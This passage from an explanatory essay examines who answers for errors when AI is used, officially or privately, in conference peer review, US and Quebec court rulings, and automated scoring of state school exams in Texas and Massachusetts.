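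The system's designers did not want it to add new ideas to a review, but this was hard to prevent. In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system's feedback suggested two questions about how the method might work on other tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, so the authors and the area chair read the model's questions as the reviewer's own. The AI use was official but not disclosed to the people relying on the review. The questions may well have improved the review. But if a second reviewer had asked the same questions after similar feedback, the area chair could not have known that they had a common source.

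ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a newer, optional assistant for a reviewing service shared by several language technology conferences. The assistant checks whether criticisms are specific and verifiable, but doesn't suggest content. It has access only to the text of the review, not the paper. The review form includes a question about which AI tools the reviewer used, and authors can see the answer. Early results look positive, but they come from only 120 reviews, and the tool itself measured the improvement.

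NeurIPS 2026 gave some reviewers an official chatbot in an experiment with volunteers. Each of a reviewer's papers was randomly assigned to one of three conditions, which allowed either no AI, open-ended conversation with a model, or conversation with more guidance. The system logs everything the reviewer and the model write, with random codes in place of names, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. This could create a record of AI use that would otherwise have been private, but the system cannot record what a reviewer asks a different chatbot.

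### Later official AI reviews

AAAI is repeating its pilot for its 2027 conference, which was due to announce final decisions on 30 November 2026. The call for papers again rules out ratings and recommendations from the AI. It says the AI reviews will have no formal role, except that area chairs, some other committee members and reviewers who have submitted their own reviews can see them. An AI review can therefore still influence a decision if the people deciding read it.

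AAAI (2026) also doesn't let reviewers who join in the second phase see the earlier reviews until they have submitted their own. This keeps them from copying one another or the official AI, but it doesn't stop two reviewers from separately asking similar chatbots for the paper's weaknesses.

Both pilots include a second official AI output, a summary of the reviewers' discussion for senior committee members. At AAAI-26, this summary listed points of agreement and disagreement between the reviews, including the AI review. If a reviewer had taken an objection from a model like GPT-5 and the AI review raised it too, the summary could present this as agreement between a human and an AI. AAAI's call for the 2027 conference instead describes summaries of agreement among human reviewers. This leaves out the official AI review, but objections that reviewers took from their own AI tools could still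 be counted as human opinions.

EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology, invited authors to opt in to AI reviews that would not inform any part of the decision process, according to its *Call for Main Conference Papers*. Authors saw these reviews only after the period for responding to human reviewers, as Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They could then rate the reviews in an anonymous survey. According to UT Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), the survey was meant to help EMNLP, AAAI and other conferences refine their practices.

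Under EMNLP's design, a false AI objection cannot cause a paper to be rejected, but the experiment also cannot show how area chairs use an AI review when they have one.

AI can enter the process even earlier. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors private feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers, separate from peer review. Such feedback may improve papers, but if the tool misses a flaw, a reviewer's similar model may miss it too.

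### Counting one opinion twice

Agreement between reviewers is valuable because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that an objection to a paper is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone reads the reviews. A reviewer would raise it 70% of the time if it were right and 20% if it were wrong. If one reviewer raises it, the probability that it is right is 78%, and if a second, independent reviewer also raises it, the probability is 92%.

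Now suppose the second reviewer asked the same model as the first, and both passed on its answer. The second review adds nothing, so the probability should stay at 78%. An area chair who does not know about the shared model will still put the probability at 92%. This double counting can happen even when everyone is honest and follows the rules. An official AI review makes it more likely, because every paper then has at least one model's opinion that a reviewer's private model could repeat.

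Statisticians have a standard way to express how much independent judgement a group provides. Suppose that *n* judges score a paper and that each score is the paper's true quality plus an error. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the errors of one judge have variance *v* (a measure of their spread), the error in the average score has variance

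(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Four judges whose errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5 count as only 1.6 independent judges. Adding more judges helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. A hundred such judges would count as slightly fewer than two independent ones.

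The same problem affects whether anyone notices a flaw. In the next invented example, four judges assess a paper with a serious flaw, and each judge or model has a 30% chance of missing it. That rate is not extreme, since AAAI's system missed 36% of the errors in its own test.

| How the judges reach their verdicts | Separate opinions | Chance that all four miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All four judge independently | 4 | 0.81% |
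| Two repeat one model's verdict | 3 | 2.7% |
| Three repeat one model's verdict | 2 | 9% |
| All four repeat one model's verdict | 1 | 30% |

Out of 1,000 such papers, about 8 would get past four independent judges, and about 90 would get past the group in which three of the four judges repeat one model's judgement. In both cases, the area chair sees four reviews that found no serious problem.

The group with three copied verdicts also has *r* = 0.5, because three of the six pairs of judges agree perfectly and the other three are unrelated. The formula gives 1.6 effective judges rather than two, the number of separate opinions, because a simple average gives the model's opinion three of the four votes. If the area chair knew about the copying, they could weight the two opinions equally and get the full value of both. Disclosure would therefore recover part of the loss, but not the two opinions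 that the reviewers never formed.

Reviewers rarely copy a model's review outright. A reviewer may reject half of the model's suggestions and add an objection of their own, so their judgement will usually be only partly correlated with the model's. Having reviewers form a view before they consult a model can preserve some independence. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to submit their original, self-written assessment along with any exchanges with the model. If they comply, someone can check which objections the reviewer had before consulting the model.

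### How similar are AI reviewers?

The available measurements suggest that reviewers can't avoid the problem just by using different chatbots, because different models may make related mistakes. Baumann and colleagues, who argue that current AI systems should not write reviews, had reviewing systems based on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude assess 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. An earlier study they cite found a similar correlation between AI reviewers, 0.48.

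AI reviews of the same paper also had more similar text than human reviews did, averaging 0.88 against 0.81 on a measure of similarity in meaning and wording. The gap was wider when the comparison included only the weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries do not fully explain it.

These figures measure agreement, which can arise without shared error. Two excellent judges would agree because both recognised the good papers. Baumann and colleagues think shared biases from similar training are a more likely explanation, but they point out that nobody has an objective measure of a paper's quality. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the 0.49 comes from shared insight and how much from shared error.

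Across 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews, the average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This suggests that the human scores were more informative, but acceptance doesn't prove a paper's quality, and the people who made that decision had read those scores. Many of these papers probably also had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores tends to predict a decision better than a single score, regardless of whether the reviewers are human or AI.

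With those reservations, the correlations give a rough idea of how private AI use affects the usefulness of an official AI review. If they were correlations between errors, one human and one AI reviewer would together be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and two AI reviewers to about 1.3. An official AI review is therefore most useful when the human reviewers beside it form their own judgements. Each reviewer who privately relies on a similar model makes the official review more redundant, even though the review itself hasn't changed.

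An official AI review could often sit beside a supposedly human review that was also generated by AI. An AI-text detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random over papers with four reviews each, 61% of papers would have at least one and about 20% would have at least two. The detector can be wrong and the spread may not be random, but even at half that rate, about a third of papers would have at least one under the same assumptions.

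Defenders of AI reviewing can reply that human reviewers are also unreliable. A 2021 NeurIPS experiment found that roughly half of accepted papers would have received a different decision with different reviewers. Humans also share some errors, such as a preference for fashionable topics. Baumann and colleagues answer that human mistakes vary more between reviewers, so some cancel out when an area chair combines several reviews, but a mistake shared by all the models remains.

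Their answer is correct but incomplete, because accuracy matters as well as independence. A very accurate model could do better than several careless people. In the example above, a single model would have to miss a flaw less than 1% of the time to match four independent judges who each miss it 30% of the time. AAAI's system fell far short of that in its own test, although newer models may do better.

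### Why average scores can hide the problem

The ICML experiment found almost no effect of its AI policies on average scores or acceptance. ICLR's feedback experiment also found no significant change in average scores and no significant difference in acceptance rates (32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without). Errors could still be correlated, because correlation changes how mistakes are distributed among papers without necessarily changing the average.

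Suppose that every paper deserves a 4 and every judge is equally likely to give it a 3 or a 5. The average score across the conference will be 4 whether or not the judges copy one another. With four independent judges, one paper in eight receives four identical scores, all of them wrong. If three of the judges repeat one model's score, that happens to half of the papers.

Acceptance rates are even less informative if a conference aims to accept a roughly fixed share of papers, because the rate will stay about the same even if the conference accepts different papers.

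Organisers would need to compare reviews of the same paper to find correlated errors. They could measure whether reviewers agree more often when they are allowed to use AI, then have independent experts check whether the shared objections are true. They could also insert known errors into papers, as AAAI did, give those papers to volunteer reviewers with and without AI, and count how often every reviewer misses the same error.

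## Who answers for a ruling when AI was used in the judge's office?

Several reviewers and an area chair share a conference's decision, but a trial judge usually signs a ruling alone. The judge's office, known as *chambers*, also includes law clerks, who help with research and drafting, and sometimes student interns. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Both later confirmed that someone in chambers had used a general-purpose AI tool. Their explanations are unusually direct evidence of how unofficial AI output can end up in a court decision.

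### Two withdrawn rulings

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued the first ruling, in a securities case against the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. It appeared on the docket, the court's public record of the case, on 30 June 2025. In a letter to Neals, Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes three kinds of error. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that its sources did not contain. It attributed quotations to court decisions that do not contain them. It said courts had refused to dismiss certain cases that they had dismissed.

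On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued the second ruling, a temporary restraining order that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to a separate letter from Grassley (2025), the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and made factual claims that the evidence did not support. It also referred to written statements from four people who appear nowhere in the case.

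The judges explained themselves that October in letters to the courts' administrators, who forwarded the letters to Grassley. The table draws on Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025).

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case |
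| Rule at the time | Chambers and the law school both banned it | The letter mentions no rule |
| Who noticed the errors | The defendants' lawyers, after 22 days | The defendants' lawyers, after 2 days |
| Changes since | A written ban on generative AI for research and drafting, and stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printouts of all cited cases |

Neals had told staff about the ban only orally, and the intern used ChatGPT without disclosing it. A written rule leaves staff no excuse for not knowing about it, but people can still break a written ban in secret, as many ICML reviewers did.

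Wingate's printouts of cited cases should expose an invented case. But most of the errors that Grassley lists in Wingate's order concerned parties, witnesses and facts, and the printouts would not reveal those. The second clerk's review is the more useful safeguard, provided that the clerk compares the draft with the case file.

Both judges say the docketed text was an early draft that had skipped the usual review, which includes software for checking citations. Neither says who posted the draft or whether the judge had read it. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", and several other sentences are nearly identical. The judges or their advisers probably shared some wording, so the letters support each other less than two separately written accounts would.

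### What the signature settles

A judge answers for a ruling issued in their name, whoever drafted it, so the responsible person is much easier to find than in a conference with thousands of reviewers. Neals could discipline the intern, and the two may share the blame, but the litigants could complain to the right person without knowing that the intern existed.

Neals called the experience "unforeseeable". This is hard to accept. He had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, presumably because staff might otherwise use it and make mistakes. Courts had also been punishing lawyers for months over AI-generated citations. On Thompson's account, a superior can also be responsible for an error this predictable.

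The signature doesn't show how an error arose, however. Grassley asked each judge to identify the tool and its version, describe exactly how staff had used it, and explain the cause of every misstatement. Each judge named a tool and a general purpose, then attributed all the errors to an unreviewed draft that had gone out by mistake. That explains why nobody caught the errors but not where they came from. Perplexity may have invented the four witnesses in the Mississippi order, or the clerk may have confused the case with another one. The letters include no prompts or outputs that would settle this.

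The people most affected also had trouble getting an explanation. The Mississippi defendants asked Wingate to preserve the original order and clarify what had happened. On 1 August, he refused, called the mistakes "clerical" and wrote that "No further explanation is warranted". The explanation came almost three months later, after a senator asked for it.

Wingate wrote in his October letter that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the legal reasoning or the final judgment. But a judge's decision on whether to pause a law depends partly on the evidence, so relying on statements from people who aren't in the case is more than a clerical error.

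Lawyers face stricter treatment than judges. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how a brief came to cite authorities that did not exist, while Wingate and Neals gave their explanations in ordinary letters. In Bovens's terms, the lawyer answered to a forum that could compel an answer and impose a penalty, whereas the judges answered to a legislator whose main means of pressure was publicity. There are good reasons to keep politicians from punishing judges for their rulings, but doing so leaves judges less accountable than lawyers if no court or disciplinary body asks the same questions.

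A higher court can sometimes correct a decision without resolving how the error arose. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Québec set aside an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on legal sources that did not exist. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) reports that the invented sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the court annulled the award because relying on them had undermined the integrity of the process, and that it did not treat the use of AI as a ground for annulment in itself. This approach protects the losing party even if nobody identifies the tool, but only from errors that someone can detect by reading the decision.

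### What happens to the flawed order

Both judges removed the original ruling from public view. In New Jersey, the docket refers readers to a short order stating that the court had entered the opinion "in error". In a footnote to the new opinion, issued on 19 August, the court said it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. Grassley was therefore mistaken when he complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. But the footnote doesn't mention ChatGPT or the false quotations, so a reader could easily assume that somebody had merely uploaded the wrong file.

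In Mississippi, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes as "backdated". The new version is not labelled as a correction. Wingate replied that no policy required a label and that the docket recorded the replacement.

The judges removed the rulings because people, especially those without lawyers, might cite them in later cases. That risk is real, but the courts could have prevented it by stamping "withdrawn" on every page and leaving the rulings in place. The Mississippi order had also been in force for three days, and people should be able to read it to find out why a court suspended a state law.

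Both clerks' offices keep copies of the originals under their records rules. The originals are also still in the case files, because the defendants in each case attached a copy to one of their filings. Anyone can therefore check Wingate's description of the errors as "clerical". When nobody attaches a copy and the original is removed, the public can see the correction but not what the court corrected.

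### AI that courts have approved

Courts also use AI officially, often for work further from the decision. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that the federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their procedural and technical rules. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit explained that the software lets the clerk's office tell people what to fix before they file again, and that it does not reject appeals.

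The Ninth Circuit also uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers, who often write their filings by hand, brought 49% of its appeals in 2025. The transcription saves staff time and may help judges understand these litigants, but it can affect a case more than a formatting check can. If a model misreads a date or leaves out a "not", the judge may answer an argument that the litigant never made. Comparing the transcript with the original wherever the wording matters guards against this.

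According to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026), employees of New York's state courts may use only AI tools on an approved list, and only after completing a training course. The list narrows down which tools an investigator would have to consider after an error, but it does not record who used which tool in a particular case, and it does not stop a clerk from consulting a chatbot on their own phone.

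### An approved writing tool for judges

The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report, Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial that gave 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the court, AI assistants for writing and research from December 2025 to March 2026. Several judges had already been using ChatGPT and similar tools on their own, and the court wanted to offer a safer alternative.

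The judges had nine AI assistants, each for a different task, such as editing text, translating it or finding articles of the Civil Code. The court blocked the assistants' access to the web and configured them to refuse to draft judgments, interpret the law, summarise long texts or help with a decision. It also told judges not to enter confidential information about ongoing cases. The writing assistant was used most, in 479 of the 893 recorded sessions.

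The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations and concluded that the problem was marginal, but its count includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. In the final survey, four of 19 judges agreed that the assistants had sometimes pointed them in a wrong or misleading direction. Six had used the assistants to summarise texts or documents, although the court had configured the assistants to refuse long ones.

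No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision. This suggests that judges aren't deliberately delegating decisions to AI, but it is weaker evidence against subtle influence, which a judge may not notice. For example, a judge who asks AI to make a paragraph clearer may get back a slightly stronger claim and prefer it.

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), a public summary of the results, explains what the assistants did and how well they performed, and discloses that the court could not guarantee that all data would stay in Canada. It does not name the 22 judges or describe any notice to the parties in their cases. Neither the court's leadership nor the justice ministry, which hosted the system, could see the judges' conversations with the assistants. A litigant could therefore learn that about one judge in nine had an approved AI assistant, but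 not whether their own judge was among them.

Judges may also keep using private tools when approved ones are available. According to the evaluation, more capable commercial products could draw judges away, and some participants found the restrictions on the approved tools too tight for research and writing. An update to the underlying model changed how the assistants behaved, so the court had to retest them all and delay the launch by several weeks. A court that wants to reconstruct what an official tool did therefore needs to record the model version as well as the tool's name.

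### How many federal judges use AI?

The best available estimate of how many federal judges use AI comes from a Northwestern University survey, described in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. The researchers randomly selected 502 federal judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30%), followed by document review (15.5%).

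Random selection makes the survey better than one open to anybody, but 78% of the selected judges did not reply. If none of those who didn't reply had used AI, the true share in the sample would be only about 14%. That is unlikely, though judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to respond. The list of tools also included AI features of established legal databases such as Westlaw, and judges used specialised legal tools more than general chatbots, so the 60% does not measure how many judges ask ChatGPT about their cases.

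The judges also reported on their staff's use of AI, and 39.8% said that others in chambers used it for legal research. This figure may be too low, because judges can only report use they know about and would have missed a case like that of Neals's intern.

Policies varied a lot between chambers:

| Policy on AI in chambers | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permit and encourage | 7.4% |
| Permit | 25.9% |
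| Discourage without formally prohibiting | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibit | about 20% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

A clerk who moves from one judge to another may therefore face discipline for something that was a normal part of the old job. Litigants in the same courthouse may also have their cases handled under opposite rules without knowing it. Training does little to reduce these differences, since 45.5% of judges said their court's administration provided none on AI.

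It is also hard to define what a ban covers. Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using common research tools, in which AI features are now unavoidable. The citation checker in Neals's chambers includes AI, and clerks have to verify its work. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and some law professors think courts would gain more by embracing the technology. Pemberton (2026) makes a similar case for practical safeguards over blanket bans in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, written after a panel of three judges for Everlaw, which sells AI tools to lawyers. No study compares error rates in chambers with different policies.

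### How the authorities have responded

The federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, just after the two withdrawals. According to a letter to Grassley (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025), the guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that users independently verify all AI output, and reminds users and those who approve AI use that they are accountable for the resulting work. It recommends only that users *consider* whether to disclose their AI use and to whom, so a judge who considers this and decides to tell nobody has followed the guidance.

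The courts did not publish the guidance, so the public knows about it mainly from this letter. A litigant who suspects that chambers ignored the guidance cannot easily check what it says.

The 24-member task force behind the guidance had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations by September 2026, according to InternetUA's account of the Reuters report. Its chair, Judge Sidney Thomas, expected more within a year, after which the federal judiciary's policymaking body would consider them. Formal rulemaking has been slower. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were close to shelving a prominent project to write court rules on AI, partly because of the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

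In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited cases that did not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the judgment was worth more than $120 million, that the defendants are appealing, and that nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The court declined to comment on the case during the appeal, but said its own AI assistants could not be responsible because the judgment was issued before their pilot began. The court had no similar record to rule out the use of private AI tools.

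In September 2026, Quebec's courts adopted common guidelines for judges. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* states that the judge remains entirely responsible for the reasoning, facts and citations, and that nobody may blame an error on the tool. The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, assess evidence or write the reasons for a decision. They allow a few minor uses under strict conditions, such as correcting the language of a text the judge has written, unless it is a draft judgment. Judges may also request a purely descriptive summary of a document or testimony, which they must check against the source.

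Some of this advice is more specific than the American guidance. The guidelines advise judges to check the parties' documents for hidden instructions before giving them to a model. They also include a non-binding checklist that judges can use to confirm that they formed their own view before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. That record could help if someone later questions the judge's independence.

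Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, argues in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the permitted uses are almost impossible to put into practice. Judges may not enter confidential information, notes on an ongoing case or unverified documents from the parties, which leaves them with little to summarise. By the guidelines' own account, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. Shniger is right, but the courts can reply that judges had no approved and secure tool at the time, so the safest advice was to use AI hardly at all. The risk is that judges who find the permitted uses too narrow will go back to using AI privately without disclosing it.

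Canada's national body for judges has also updated its guidelines. Vernier (2026) reports in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* that the October 2026 version sorts AI uses into permitted, limited and prohibited.

A New York bill would treat "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order as misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can publicly admonish judges or remove them from office, would investigate how culpable the judge was and whether the invented law had affected the outcome. The bill would not ban judges from using AI. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it in November 2026 and plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

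This would give litigants a body with the power to question the judge and impose consequences, which they lacked in Mississippi. But as the Queens Daily Eagle describes it, the bill concerns made-up statutes and cases. Neals's opinion mostly misquoted and misdescribed real cases, while Wingate's order got the parties and the evidence wrong. Even if the bill applied to federal judges, it is unclear whether it would cover either ruling. A definition that included invented evidence and quotations would fit the known incidents much better.

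### Should judges have to disclose their use of AI?

None of these measures requires a judge to tell the parties about AI use. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, Lee (2026) objects that a losing litigant receives the reasons for a decision but cannot know how the judge produced them. The only reliable sign of AI use is a false citation, so the parties' lawyers have to check everything. Lee, a lawyer, thinks a short notice from the court would be fairer.

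This matters for appeals under Canadian law. Lee describes *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, in which a trial judge copied much of the plaintiffs' written argument almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that a judge decided independently unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not really considered the issues. The defendants in *Cojocaru* could see the copying by comparing the judgment with the plaintiffs' argument, but a litigant whose judge copied from a chatbot has nothing to compare the judgment with.

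Lee thinks a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail this test. That seems too sweeping, since a judge who has a model shorten a finished paragraph has still considered the issues. But the appeal court could tell whether the judge had done so only if it knew what the model had done.

Disclosure also matters because parties have a right to respond to what may influence the decision. If a judge asks a chatbot how an industry normally works and relies on the answer without telling the parties, neither side can challenge it. The Quebec guidelines advise against this, but without disclosure the parties cannot tell whether the judge followed the advice.

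The main argument against disclosing a judge's conversations with AI is that deliberation is confidential. Judges keep their drafts, notes and conversations with clerks private so that they can test an argument, change their minds and resist outside pressure. A judge's questions to a chatbot may be just as revealing. If a judge asked for the strongest case for the defendant and later ruled for the plaintiff, the defendant would quote that conversation in the appeal. Judges who expected this might stop exploring opposing arguments, which would make their decisions worse.

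Judges don't reveal which clerk researched a point or wrote a first draft, but this is only a partial argument against stricter disclosure rules for AI, because the comparison is imperfect. The judge chooses and supervises the clerk, can ask how they reached a conclusion, and can discipline them. A commercial model may also be advising one of the parties in the same case.

Confidentiality is a strong reason to protect the content of the conversations, but a much weaker reason to hide that they took place. A notice could say that a clerk used a named tool to summarise witness statements and that the judge checked the summary against the transcript, without revealing what the judge thought of the witnesses. In their letters, Neals and Wingate disclosed the tool, the type of user and the general task without exposing any deliberations. Quebec's checklist has judges consider whether their planned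 use of AI would harm public trust if it were disclosed. If it would not, they should have little to lose by disclosing it.

The practical objections are more serious. If a rule covered every product with AI in it, nearly every judgment would carry the same notice and lawyers would stop reading it. Judges who disclosed harmless use might also face more appeals than judges who kept quiet, and research on disclosure suggests that honesty can put people at a disadvantage. Judges also cannot disclose AI use they do not know about. A compulsory notice from Neals would have been false or missing, because the intern had not disclosed using ChatGPT.

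The strongest case is therefore for a narrow duty of disclosure. Staff would have to tell the judge about any use of AI, and the judge would have to tell the parties if a model had researched the law, summarised evidence or drafted any of the reasons. Spelling and formatting would be exempt. Chambers would keep the prompts and outputs confidential, but a court or conduct commission could inspect them privately if a party identified a specific error that the ruling itself could not explain. A clerk could still hide the use of a chatbot, but would be breaching a duty to the judge. The judge could no longer answer the parties' questions by saying that no explanation is warranted.

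## Who answers for a grade when both the exam system and the marker may use AI?

A judge's signature shows who answers for a ruling, but an exam score usually has no name on it. In Texas, software alone scores most of the written answers on the state's reading exams. These scores are official AI judgements, and the state keeps records of them. A teacher who privately asks a chatbot what mark an essay deserves is using AI unofficially, and the student may see only the mark.

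There is good evidence on how official scoring systems work and fail, but much less on how many markers privately rely on chatbots or how schools and universities handle complaints about it.

### How the official scorer works

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) are the state's school exams. Texas introduced an "automated scoring engine" for their written answers in December 2023. In spring 2024, the reading and English exams had 24 written questions, eight of them essays, and the engine scored 9.69 million answers. The process has five steps, which Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) and Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describe:

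1. Teachers agree on scores for sample answers from a trial of the questions. Human scorers train on these samples and must pass a test before they can score.
2. The contractor Cambium trains the engine on human-scored answers. The engine measures features such as grammar, spelling and meaning, and predicts the score a person would give.
3. During the exam period, the engine scores every answer and calculates a confidence value, which estimates how likely its score is to match a person's.
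4. Some answers go to human scorers, who do not see the engine's score. The human score becomes the final one.
5. Cambium retrains the engine on human scores from the current exam, then has it score all the answers again.

People gave the final score for 28.2% of answers in spring 2024. The engine sent them these answers for three reasons:

| Reason | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
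| Unusual answer or pattern of scores | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.4% |

An answer counts as "low confidence" if its confidence value falls in the lowest tenth. The original engine and the retrained one each flagged their own lowest tenth, so more than a tenth of answers went to people because of low confidence.

Some answers, such as those that are very short or mostly copied, receive a zero without anyone reading them. Among third-grade essays, 9.6% had eight words or fewer, and another 5.4% had at least 80% of their text match the exam materials.

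State officials stress that the engine is not generative AI. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor, who rejects the idea that people are "casually throwing student responses into ChatGPT". Ho advises Texas on its exams and testified for the state in a legal dispute over them, but the distinction is fair. The engine produces scores rather than text, so it cannot invent a quotation, though it can still give a good essay a bad score.

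### What agreement can and can't show

Cambium compares the engine's scores with human scores in three ways.

*Exact agreement* is the share of answers that get the same score from two scorers. The engine's exact agreement with people may be up to 5.25 percentage points lower than people's exact agreement with each other.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* takes account of the size of each disagreement:

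kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the size of each disagreement, so one disagreement of three points counts as much as nine of one point. For essays, kappa must be at least 0.7.

The *standardised mean difference* shows whether the engine scores higher or lower than people on average. It is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and it must not exceed 0.15 in either direction.

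All 24 questions met these standards on the random sample. This is good evidence that the engine usually scores as a trained person would, although Cambium was evaluating its own product. The measures assume that human scores are correct, so they cannot detect a mistake that people and the engine both make. They are also averages over thousands of answers, so a rare but serious fault would hardly change them.

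### The wrong scores in Massachusetts

Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that Massachusetts's exam system, MCAS, gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 2025. The account comes mainly from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), which attributed the errors to "a technical issue".

A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some students' scores did not match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. Two were off by one or two points, but she gave the third six out of seven, where it had originally received zero. After DESE learned of the problem, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE says the rescoring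 was finished in early August. It spoke publicly about the errors in September, after the television station NBC10 reported them.

DESE said an average of one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts. That can't be right if all 1,400 essays were in those districts, because the average would be almost ten essays per district.

According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, software gives the first score to every essay in grades 3–8, and people check 10% of them. If the errors were spread evenly, a random 10% check would have included about 140 of the 1,400 misscored essays. But those 140 would have been among roughly 75,000 checked essays and would have lowered exact agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to give anyone a reason to investigate under the Texas standard.

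Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking only 10% may not be enough for such important exams. A larger sample would help, but following up every extreme disagreement in the existing sample would be cheaper. An essay that gets zero from the software and six from a person deserves attention, even if the scores agree well on average. In grade 10, every essay already receives one score from software and one from a person, so a gap like that should be easy to find.

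### Who was able to notice

The Lowell teacher could compare the scores with the essays because DESE releases some essays to schools. In 2025, it released about half of the essays from grades 3–8, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Using Early Release Data Files* (2025). Teachers of the other students had the scores but not the essays.

Discrepancies also had to be reported within a set period. Boston.com places the teacher's report within that period, but Massachusetts DESE's *Reporting schedule* gives the formal window as 6–11 August and states that DESE would not review later reports. Families usually receive full score reports in the fall. In DESE's webinar on the following year's exams, *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026), officials told schools to share early results only with their own staff. A parent who would have spotted the mistake therefore had to rely on a teacher to find it first.

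This safeguard will soon weaken for younger students. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised MCAS Grades 3–8 ELA Tests*, students in grades 3–5 will write shorter "extended responses" instead of essays from 2027. Software will still score them, with some human checks, but DESE will not release individual students' responses. An elementary school teacher could no longer find an error the way the Lowell teacher did. DESE will publish sample answers, which show how scoring should work but not what went wrong for a particular child.

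It is unclear what Cognia owed beyond the investigation and rescoring, which would depend on its contract. Boston.com mentions no fine or compensation. But states can penalize a contractor severely. The Daily Leader's *State Board Ends Assessment Contract with NWEA Due to Preliminary Reporting Error* reports that Mississippi dropped its testing company after mistakes in preliminary results in 2024. That case did not necessarily involve AI, but it shows that an education authority can hold a company to account without first deciding which employee or program was at fault.

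### Appealing a score in Texas

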